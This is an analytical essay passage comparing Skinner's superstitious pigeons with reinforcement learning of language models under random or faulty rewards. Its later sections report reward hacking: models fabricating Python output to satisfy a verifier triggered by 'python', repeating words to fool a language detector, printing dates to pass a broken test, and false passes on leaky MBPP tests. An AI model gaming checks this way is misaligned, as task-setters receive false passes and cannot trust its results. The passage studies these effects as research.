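The first term is the probability of a reward when the animal acts, and the second is the probability when it doesn't. The result is positive if acting makes a reward more likely, negative if it makes a reward less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

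Suppose a pigeon spends 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, in Skinner's cage and gets food every 15 seconds, 60 times in all. It hops during 600 of those seconds, spread evenly over the session. About 40 of the 60 feedings will then arrive while it is hopping and 20 while it is doing something else:

40/600 − 20/300 = 0.067 − 0.067 = 0

Food has arrived 40 times when the bird happened to be hopping. On Skinner's account, each of these coincidences strengthens the hop. A bird that could tell that the food did not depend on its hopping would have no reason to hop.

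Real pigeons don't spread their movements evenly between feedings. Suppose the bird rests for the first 5 seconds of each interval and hops for the last 10. All 60 feedings now arrive while it is hopping, so the measured contingency is 60/600 − 0/300 = 0.1, even though hopping still has no effect on the food. Hopping and food occur together because both depend on the time since the last feeding. Comparing moments equally long after the last feeding removes the influence of timing. In the fifteenth second, food comes with probability 1 whether or not the bird hops, so the contingency is 1 − 1 = 0.

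Skinner wrote that delivering food every 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever pigeons usually do 15 seconds after eating, which gives an overall "net contingency". So a bird that hopped before every meal would not have misread its experience. It could find out that the hop was useless only by sometimes not hopping when food was due.

### What animals and people can detect

Giving a reward soon after an action is not enough to keep an animal repeating it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite experiments in which rewards came right after an action but were just as likely at other times, and the animals performed the action less often. *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* reports a similar result in mice. Once the mice had learned to press a lever for food, the researchers delivered food at random times instead, every 80 seconds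 on average. After eight days the mice pressed the lever much less than on the first day, but they went to collect food as often as before.

People also notice changes in contingency. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained students for three days to press keys for points. At first, a press brought a reward 60% of the time and waiting never did, a contingency of 0.6. Then waiting began to bring a reward 90% of the time, while a press still brought one 60% of the time, so the contingency fell to −0.3. The students had been pressing in about 90% of seconds, and this dropped to between 40% and 60%. They cut back just as much on a key they had practised four times as long.

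This does not quite refute Skinner, since rewards also came straight after waiting, and more often. They could therefore have strengthened waiting at the expense of pressing just by following it closely. Ingvarsson and Fernandez discuss a similar explanation for a treatment in which therapists give attention or treats on a timer. If a child behaves badly to get attention, giving it on a timer generally reduces the bad behaviour, perhaps because the child now gets most of the attention while doing other things. The free rewards seem to strengthen bad behaviour by accident only rarely, though Skinner's pigeons had led many therapists to worry about this.

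Researchers have also tested whether pigeons can tell if they caused an event. Peter Killeen did this in 1978, and Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the test with six birds in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023). A pigeon pecked at a blue light, which went out because of a peck on half of the trials and by itself on the other half. The bird then chose between two side keys, one for each cause, and correct choices sometimes earned food. Killeen's birds were right on 80% to 90% of trials. The six birds in the 2023 study also did well when the event was the light going out.

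The pigeons did much worse when the event was three seconds of food, and extra training did not bring them far above chance. A bird that wrongly took credit for food would tend to choose "I did it", but these birds instead preferred the right-hand key, whatever it stood for. Their poor performance therefore does not clearly support Skinner, even though food was also the event in his experiment. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that eating interferes with the bird's memory of what came before it, or makes the bird turn away from the keys. The result leaves open whether a pigeon in Skinner's cage could tell that its hop was useless.

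In Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe's *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (2024), 371 students clicked on a circle and then judged whether their click had caused what followed. They were right about 80% of the time. When they were wrong, they tended to credit their own click, especially if they had gained points. Even so, few people seem to develop fixed rituals in the laboratory. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which 20 students could pull three levers and got rewards whatever they did, and only three developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

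### Habits that outlast their rewards

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that, once an animal has learned an action through real rewards, rewards that no longer depend on the action can keep it going. In 1970 Allen Neuringer rewarded pigeons for their first three pecks at a key, then gave them food regardless of what they did. The pigeons kept pecking. *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one later attempt to repeat the result, which succeeded in 1989 with pigeons that had never been in an experiment before.

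Even this effect is limited. In many other studies, pigeons that had learned to peck for food pecked less once the food became free, and often almost stopped. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe the maintenance of learned behaviour by free food as "rare and fleeting". Timberlake and Lucas's trained birds stopped both pecking the wall and turning in circles.

Pecking at a lit key may also be a special case, because pigeons do it even when it earns no reward. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes experiments by Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins, who lit a key shortly before each delivery of food. The birds did not have to peck, but 68 of 70 did so within 160 trials. In a later experiment by other researchers, pigeons kept pecking even though each peck cancelled the food. Neuringer's birds may therefore have kept pecking because frequent food and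 a bright target set it off, and the accidental pairings may have had little effect. Timberlake and Lucas explain the persistence this way.

Free rewards can sometimes maintain a habit that earned rewards established, at least for a while, though the reason is disputed. Skinner's belief that free rewards can also create a habit out of an arbitrary movement is more doubtful. Pigeons in later experiments behaved much alike, which suggests that his birds were mostly doing what hungry pigeons tend to do around food. The best evidence for his view is still his hopping bird, which took up walking after its second spell without food, but that is only one bird, and none of the four birds in Timberlake and Lucas's version of the test did the same.

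### How superstition differs from deviance

On either explanation, a superstitious pigeon differs from Davidson's gunman because its hop plays no part in bringing the food. The hopper would have appeared at the same second if the bird had stood still. The gunman's shot did lead to the death, by way of the pigs, which makes his case one of consequential deviance.

The accidental repair to the date program was a deviant success, because the program would have stayed broken without the edit. If the agent also listed the project's files twice along the way, the listing is like the hop, because the tests would have passed without it.

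The τ-bench tasks where a ticket change is forbidden are closer to Skinner's pigeon experiment, because an agent that does nothing leaves the booking in the right state. But the agent can still lose its reward by changing the booking, whereas the pigeon got food whatever it did.

The two problems also need different remedies. A learner that measured contingency perfectly would stop hopping and stop listing files twice, but it would keep making the accidental edit and printing the dates to get past the broken test, because both make a pass more likely. The superstitious learner is wrong about what brings the reward, while a learner that repeats a deviant success or a false pass can be right about it. Researchers can also reward a learning program regardless of what it does, as with the pigeons, by rewarding a language model at random or by giving one learner, a yoked copy, the rewards that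 another has earned.

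## Learning machines given reward that does not depend on what they do

A feedback loop of chance pairings with reward builds up habits in a very simple learning program, though Skinner may have been wrong that chance pairings with food built up his pigeons' rituals in this way.

### A superstitious learner with two actions

Suppose a REINFORCE learner chooses between actions A and B and always gets a reward of 1. It keeps a number for each action, its preference, and the probability of A depends on the gap d between the two preferences:

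P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The gap starts at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. Suppose the learner happens to take A. Without a baseline, the credit is the whole reward, 1. With a step size of 1, the update raises the preference for A by 0.5 and lowers the preference for B by 0.5. The gap is now 1, so the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, even though the learner would have got the same reward for B.

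If the learner had taken B, the probability of A would have fallen to 27%. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected change is zero. But each learner has moved one way or the other, and it is more likely to repeat its last action and be rewarded for it again. Ten repetitions in a row bring that action's probability to 95%. This learner takes the same action on its first ten turns about a third of the time, while a fair coin gives the same result on its first ten tosses about once in 512 tries.

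The average change in the gap, for a step size of 1, is:

average change in d = 2 × P(A) × P(B) × (average reward for A − average reward for B)

When the reward is 1 or 0, the last bracket is the contingency, as in the pigeon experiments. REINFORCE therefore responds to contingency on average, even without a baseline. But each learner has only one history, and early coincidences can dominate it.

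### How long the habit lasts

A learner with a 95% chance of taking A drops back to about 75% if it happens to take B. This will eventually happen, because the chance of taking B after t repetitions of A is roughly 1/(2t), and these chances add up without limit.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this behaviour by its committal rate. This is how fast the probability of doing anything else would shrink, as a power of the number of steps, if a learner took the same action forever. For the learner above, the rate is 1. If the rate is greater than 1, the chances of trying something else at each step add up to a finite number, and the learner may never try it.

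In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that this can trap a learner on the worse action. They used natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE whose steps do not shrink as the policy becomes one-sided. One action always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0, but they set the baseline at −1, so even the worse action received a credit of +1. In 100 runs with each of three step sizes, the learner got stuck on the worse action in 5% of runs with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest. They also proved that the chance of taking the worse action forever is greater than zero.

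*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that plain REINFORCE eventually settles on the best action, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this result to any step size. Both proofs assume that no two actions have the same average reward, so they don't cover the superstitious learner, whose two actions have the same average reward.

### What a baseline removes

If the reward is always 1 and the baseline is 1, every action gets a credit of zero and the learner stays at 50%. GRPO has the same property. Random reward is different, as the first update of the two-action learner shows:

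| Reward | Baseline | Probability of the action taken, after one update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | None | 73% |
| Always 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 or 0, by coin toss | None | 73% after a 1, 50% after a 0 |
| 1 or 0, by coin toss | 0.5 | 62% after a 1, 38% after a 0 |

Without a baseline, a coin toss can only strengthen the action the learner took or leave it alone, so Skinner's loop still operates, though more slowly. With the baseline, the toss is as likely to weaken the action as to strengthen it, which removes the loop, but the policy still drifts at random. The steps get smaller as the policy comes to favor one action, so a learner that drifts close to always choosing the same action can stay there for a long time.

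The baseline has to be about right. If it is too low, the learner tends to strengthen whatever it does, as in the experiment by Chung and colleagues. A baseline that is too high tends to make the learner weaken whatever it does, which slows learning but makes it less likely to get stuck on a worse action. In another of their examples, three actions pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline that makes the updates least noisy can fall below 0.7, so the learner can settle on the second-best action. A higher baseline made the updates noisier but guaranteed that the learner would find the best action.

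*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses learners with many actions and finds that they do not drift, on average, towards any one of a set of equally rewarded actions. Gupta and Joshi describe the strength of the learning signal by the multiplier 1 − f − r, which also appears in the formula for the pass rate. Here f is the rate at which failures pass, and r is the rate at which successes fail. When a coin toss decides the grade, f and r are both 0.5, so the multiplier is zero.

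A machine can learn even when its reward depends only weakly on what it does. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, in which researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. When the researchers inverted the rewards on half the questions, the model did not learn.

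### Random rewards for a language model

The best-known experiment with random rewards had a surprising result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, and rewarded its answers by coin toss instead of checking them. Its score on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points after training with true rewards.

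The researchers also varied the probability of a reward. The final gain was similar whether each attempt had a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, though the time it took varied. When no attempt got a reward, nothing changed, as the theory predicts for a constant reward.

The gains did not carry over to Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, whose scores stayed flat or fell. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every kind of reward except the random one. (The other kinds included rewards for a particular wrong answer, or for putting any answer in a box. These depend on what the model writes, so they do not test for superstition.)

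The main change Shao and colleagues found was that the model wrote Python code more often. It could not run code, so it wrote both the program and the supposed output. Before training, it did this in 65% of its solutions, and about 61% of those were right, compared with roughly a third of the others. Training with random reward raised the share of solutions containing code to 95.6%.

Much of the gain required no learning. When the researchers started each answer with a sentence saying that the solution would use Python, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. With true rewards, the use of code first rose and then gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

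### Clipping

Random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so something else must explain the gain. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a typical setting, an update stops pushing a token upwards once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value. A token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Clipping also stops the random credits from cancelling on average, as they otherwise would, and Shao and colleagues argue that this favours what the model was already likely to write.

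They turned clipping off in three different ways. None of these runs improved reliably within 650 updates, though results varied a lot and some runs improved by chance. They first presented clipping as a hypothesis, but in the revised 2026 abstract they give it as their explanation and say the gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model and got the opposite result. Performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This size comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because large random updates can cancel out over time while a small consistent bias accumulates. Their training runs are a more serious objection, but runs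 without clipping vary so much that the two groups may have got different results by chance.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's choices more predictable and that turning it off made them more varied. They also calculated that, without clipping, random reward on average makes a policy with two actions more one-sided if the more likely action has a probability below about 82%, and less one-sided if its probability is above that.

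### Test questions seen in training

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had already been trained on the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions. On a newer set of problems, it completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

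On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from the prompt. Before training, the model scored much worse when the question came in a chat format it had no experience with, and training largely brought it back to the score it got without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly object that the experiment's starting scores understate what the model could already do with ordinary prompting.

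Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the trained model. They traced the new correct answers to a few middle layers and found that turning certain neurons there up or down raised or lowered the gain on questions the model had probably memorised. However, they identified these questions partly by whether the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen with questions it had learned to reason about. They also tracked the model's confidence in memorised answers, but did so while training it with rewards for wrong answers, not random rewards. On the newer problems they found a small gain, which they attribute to better formatting or existing ability.

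### How strong the model already was

A third explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that strong models can tolerate random reward. Suppose 14 of 16 attempts at a problem are right. Correct rewards would give the right attempts a total credit of 14 × (1 − 14/16) = 1.75, before dividing by the standard deviation. If only 8 are right, the total is 4. With random reward, this credit averages zero, so a strong model loses less.

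This explains why random reward does less damage to a strong model, but not why it would improve one. On average, random reward removes all of the useful credit in both cases. A very weak model also has little to lose, since 2 right attempts out of 16 would give the same total of 1.75.

Gains from random reward aren't limited to Qwen models. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 updates of random reward without clipping, although its training became unstable soon afterwards. It also improved with clipping, while a smaller Qwen maths model gained less. The Llama result isn't clear evidence against memorisation, though, because Chen and colleagues say that both the Llama base model and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

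### Ability the model wasn't using

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random reward to look for dormant ability, meaning things a model does not yet do reliably but could with a little more training. They prove that random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the model and the prompts.

They compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training on web text and one from soon after it began training on more carefully selected data. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times. When the stored answers came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points on newly generated arithmetic problems and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7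 points. Both versions were rewarded for the same answers, so the quality of those answers cannot explain why the later version gained more.

When each version wrote its own answers, true rewards raised the earlier version from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Random rewards raised the later version from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of these runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. The ability to benefit from random rewards did not last. Across 12 versions from this later stage, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

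In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The best-run figures overstate how well the method works, because picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. Still, the contrast suggests that the instruction made the model produce something like mathematical reasoning, which random rewards could then strengthen.

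The explanations are compatible. Memorised questions and the chat format probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not for OLMo's gains on new arithmetic problems. In all of the explanations, the improvement comes from something the model could already do, but they differ on whether that was recall, a useful style of working or a more general skill.

### Two copies of one model

Random reward differs from true reward both in how often it arrives and in what it depends on. Psychologists separate these two differences by yoking. In a classic experiment, one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner got the same shocks but had a panel that did nothing. Later, most of the dogs whose panels had done nothing failed to learn to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier.

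Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied this design to copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Each copy played a game in which it answered A or B twice. The contingent copy got a reward of 1 with 90% probability if it answered B and then A, and with 10% probability otherwise. Its yoked twin got the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Either copy lost 0.2 if it chose B first, to represent the effort of pressing the panel.

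All the copies in the eight pairs had learned to answer B and then A before the game began. During the game, the contingent copies gave this answer in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes and the yoked copies in 634. The yoked copies answered A both times in 2,369 episodes, compared with 23 for the contingent copies. The yoked copies had learned to avoid the cost, the only part of the result they could affect.

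A superstitious learner of Skinner's kind would have behaved differently. The yoked copies got a reward in about nine episodes out of ten, and at first most of those rewards could have followed the answer they already knew. But the training method subtracted the average reward of the other episodes in the group, which removed most of the credit for a reward that nearly always came. The harm was small but reliable. The totals combine all eight copies, so they don't show whether any one copy also developed its own habit.

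Schulz built the experiment to study later learning, not superstition. After the game, each copy learned a new task with different answer symbols. Averaged over training, the contingent copies' gain in expected reward was 4.02 points larger than that of their yoked twins (uncertainty range 2.76 to 5.16), and it was larger in all eight pairs. Both groups ended near the maximum, so the contingent copies' advantage was that they learned faster.

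Schulz tested whether the yoked copies had been harmed by comparing them with copies that had done no reward learning. The two groups learned about equally fast, so the contingent copies' advantage over the yoked copies came mostly from the benefit of controlling the reward rather than from harm to the yoked copies. Much of that benefit could have come from practice, since copies trained to imitate the contingent copies' answers did nearly as well.

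A second experiment removed this possibility by giving both copies the same answers, written in advance, and the same number of rewards. The rewards came after one particular answer for the contingent copy and after random answers for the other copy. The contingent copy still learned a different task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.67 points. The models were small, the games were artificial, and Schulz changed only part of the models' weights.

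### Pigeons and models

In both pigeons and language models, reward that does not depend on behaviour may mostly produce more of the behaviour that was already likely. Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons all moved along the wall by the hopper instead of each acquiring its own ritual. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python in most of its solutions, and it wrote more after training. Under Skinner's account, we would expect different training runs to develop different habits too, but the Qwen runs with different chances of reward ended up with similar scores.

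This is an analogy, and nobody has shown that the two effects have a common cause. It breaks down in several places:

- Food makes a hungry pigeon behave in certain ways as soon as it arrives. A reward has no effect on a language model while it is answering, and acts only later, when the training program changes the weights. The nearest counterpart to food may be the maths instruction in the prompt, without which OLMo did not improve.
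- The pigeons got food at every interval. The equivalent for GRPO is a constant reward, which changes nothing. The models changed only when some attempts got a reward and others did not.
- The birds behaved alike, but training runs that started from the same version of OLMo differed greatly, and about half of them gained little.
- A pigeon's movements did not bring food, and they had no other obvious use. Qwen's habit of writing code did not bring reward either, but it made the answers more accurate on a test that played no part in the training.
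- Some of the models' improvement may come from remembering the test questions, which has no counterpart in the pigeon experiments.

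## When a credited accident becomes a regular method

In the random-reward experiments, no way of answering earned more on average than any other. But if a verifier repeats its mistakes, training can turn an accident it once credited into a regular method.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a verifier might pass one in five wrong answers, whatever they look like. The model can't learn to get more of these passes, so the error rate stays the same during training. An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the problem or the answer, such as a particular word. Its rate can rise during training because the model can learn to produce the feature. The broken test in the date example makes a systematic error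 because it passes any output containing the digit 1.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. They multiply the learning signal by 1 − f − r, which leaves it pointing the right way as long as this multiplier is positive. Gupta and Joshi report some exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers inverted 30% of the rewards, although the multiplier was still 0.4. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting far from the original model, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

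### A planted false pass

To find out what systematic errors do, Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they could compute the right answers, they could reward a model with a deliberately faulty verifier and use a correct one to see what it had really learned. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of the sums right. These are its scores after 500 updates with different verifiers:

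| Verifier's error | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% |
| Fails half of the right answers, at random | 84.1% |
| Passes half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Passes any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors cost this model little, though they cost the larger OLMo3-7B up to 13.5 points.

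The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a different way of answering with each, rather than just adding the word to a normal answer. With "Certainly", they mostly opened with the word and then did the sum properly. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the grades gave the models nothing more to learn from and they stopped improving.

With "python", the models learned to write a program they could not run and then make up its output. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, one answer was −33.054. Pretending to run code had made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate in the random-reward experiment, but here it replaced the calculation that would have produced the right answer.

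### Which triggers take hold

Egashira and colleagues explain these outcomes by how often the trigger appears before training and by its conditional advantage:

conditional advantage = average credit, under a correct verifier, of the answers that contain the trigger

The value is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers, and negative if they tend to be worse. To test this, they chose about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo3-7B already used and trained one copy of the model with each phrase as the trigger. Here are four of them:

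| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase with a negative advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions and never answered. A rare phrase with a negative advantage died out because the correct answers that earned credit mostly did not contain it. Phrases with a positive advantage spread even when rare, and the model's accuracy then levelled off.

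Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's initial frequency times its conditional advantage. This product does not rank these four cases correctly. It is about −0.017 for "reason step by", −0.008 for "let me verify", +0.011 for "add the first" and +0.033 for "to the result", yet "let me verify" did the least damage. Treating the two factors separately fits the results better. The sign of the advantage mostly determines whether a trigger that spreads causes a collapse or a plateau, while the frequency determines whether a harmful trigger spreads at all.

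A trigger can spread only if the model produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned the sums as if the verifier had no flaw.

The trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not end in collapse. When it worked half the time, the models did not adopt it, and they learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason, because the conditional advantage depends on a correct verifier and not on how often the faulty one errs. A likelier reason is that a made-up answer earned 0.5 on average, while a correct one always earned 1. The trick earned more on average at first, when Qwen got about one sum in five right, so the model must have improved before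 it could learn the trick. This resembles the race that Bottman and Oblomkov found between honest attempts and bluffing.

The share of wrong answers a verifier accepts at the start is a poor predictor of the harm it does. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one with a verifier that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

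A model can also learn odd ways around a verifier that rejects good work. One verifier failed every answer written in English, so almost nothing passed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misidentify them. Both then learned to do the sums.

Using a correct verifier for one update in ten was enough to prevent most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse took one in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to write it alongside correct working.

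### Gaps in a real set of tests

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors already in the tests of MBPP, a widely used collection of short programming exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred tests per exercise, which catch many wrong programs that pass the original tests.

The experiment had two arms of five training runs each. Every run trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 updates. One arm got its rewards from the original tests and the other from the extra tests. The author preregistered the main comparison, fixing the design, measures and criteria before seeing the data, and repeated the experiment with two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters.

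The original tests were easier to pass, and the models trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, the author's audit confirmed 47.57% as wrong. That share was 68.84% under the first version of the audit's rules and 59.91% under a later one. It fell as the author found more cases where the extra tests were wrong or used invalid inputs.

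On 292 tasks that neither arm had trained on, the arm with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better (uncertainty range −0.42 to +0.74). The author had decided in advance to call the harm small if the data ruled out a gap of 1.5 points, which it did.

The false passes did not become more common either. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The author then ran the other two models for 800 updates and again found no growth, though for one of them the check for growth had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

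### Selection or learned exploitation

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* attributes the false passes to selection of errors the model was already making, not to learned exploitation, in which training makes those errors more common. One reason is that the share of false passes did not grow.

The author also sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 gaps, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among those from the trained models. On the gap that let through the most wrong code, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another, so the model had not settled on a trick. The author searched for signs of deliberate cheating and found none.

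GRPO credits every pass in a group equally, so it doesn't favor a wrong program over a correct one when both pass. But in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extra tests. All the positive credit in those groups went to wrong programs, which gave training some opportunity to teach the errors.

The preregistration covered the comparison on new tasks and the growth test, but the author added the audit of wrong programs and the argument for selection after seeing the data. There was a possible sign of some harm on the new tasks whose original tests had gaps, where the first model did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests, but the second did 1.39 points better.

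The models also learned little overall. Both arms of the main experiment improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so it is not surprising that neither learned much exploitation. They may also have had little practice on each task. The paper gives 8.82% as the false passes' share of rewarded attempts in one place and of all attempts in another. Only the second fits the finding that about 15% of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests. If the second is right, each run made about 6,400 attempts in 800 groups of eight, and each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times.

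### Reconciling the two experiments

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the experiments by arguing that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. Writing fake Python got past Egashira and colleagues' verifier on every problem, so credit from thousands of different arithmetic problems strengthened one habit. In MBPP, a program that wrongly passes because of a gap in one exercise's tests earns nothing on the next exercise, so there may be no general habit to strengthen.

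The amount of learning also differed. Training with a correct verifier improved Qwen3-1.7B by 65 points on its sums, so the model had a lot to learn, and a faulty verifier could teach it something else.

Selection still played a part in the planted-trigger experiment, because the models that collapsed had already been writing some Python before training. Training then made Python nearly universal. The leaky-test experiment shows that real gaps don't always change a model's habits, at least in small models and short runs. It is weak evidence about longer training, or about a real verifier with a weakness that can be exploited on every task, as some language models that grade answers have.

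### Whether a learned route is still an accident

When a model has learned to pass by an odd route, it seems wrong to call its next pass a lucky accident. One argument for this goes as follows:

1. A success is deviant when the route to it doesn't match the agent's own way of bringing the result about.
2. Reinforcement can make an odd route the agent's regular way of bringing the result about.
3. So after such training, a success by the odd route is no longer deviant for the agent, even if the person who set the task would still object to it.

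The idea that deviance is a mismatch fits the human cases if the agent's "way" means a plan. Suppose Davidson's gunman learns from the first death that his shots stampede wild pigs, and then fires near the herd to kill someone else. The second killing is intentional because the pigs are now part of his plan. But if he learns nothing, and keeps aiming at people and missing while the pigs trample them, he succeeds regularly but never in the way he planned. Regular success therefore removes deviance only if the agent's plan also changes, or if the agent has no plan apart from its habits.

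Reinforcement can make an odd route regular, as the "python" experiment shows, but only if the route keeps working. The agent that fixed the date program by accident had blamed the wrong function. Repeating that mistake will rarely help with the next bug, so training on many tasks should not strengthen it. The agent also replaced hand-written date code with the language's standard tools, which will often help. If training makes this a habit, the accident has become a good method, and the person who set the task has no reason to object.

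Printing the dates to get past the broken test could become just as regular, but the programs would stay broken. Nothing would be going wrong by the model's own standard, if it has one, but every pass would be false by the task-setter's standard. That is a more serious problem than deviance, because the task-setter never gets the intended result.

OLMo's repeated English words fall in between. The sums were right, so the task-setter got the intended result, but the words were there only to get past a faulty check.

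### Whether a policy has a plan

The argument's conclusion depends on what a trained policy has in place of a plan. In his account of how learning can supply reasons for behaviour, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the triggering cause of an event, which sets it off, from its structuring cause, which explains why the trigger has that effect. His *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

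Dretske thought that learning can be the structuring cause in animals. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and likes the taste. The sight of a red pellet puts its visual system into a certain state, and learning connects that state to pecking. For Dretske, the state becomes a belief that a red pellet is there, since it came to control the pecking because of what it indicates.

We can describe the "python" model in a similar way, although nobody has looked for the relevant state inside it. Before training, recognising a sum sometimes led the model to write fake code. Each time that code passed the verifier, the connection grew stronger, until the model wrote fake code for nearly every sum. The first pass happened because a habit of the model coincided with a fault in the verifier, but later passes happened because earlier ones had earned reward.

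*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) raises two objections to this account that matter here. One is that reasons do not seem to require a history. If someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain their actions by their reasons. Likewise, if an engineer wrote the weights of the "python" model by hand, the copy would behave exactly like the trained model, and it would be odd to call the copy's passes accidents and the original's a method.

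Ludwig's other objection is that beliefs do not lead to fixed behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I might do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. A learned connection between one inner state and one kind of output lacks this flexibility, so it gives the model a habit rather than a plan. An agent with a plan to get past the verifier would drop the fake code once it learned that the code no longer worked, but a habit might continue until further training removed it. Egashira and colleagues did not test which of these their models would do.

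Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. A program that learns to label photographs from correctly labelled examples would meet them, and Butlin does not think it is an agent. He also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce outputs because of what they lead to later in the episode. Reinforcement learners meet this condition. A system that learned from examples to copy a reinforcement learner would not, even if it behaved identically. Butlin accepts that history matters, and says that an exact copy of a person that formed by chance would not immediately be an agent.

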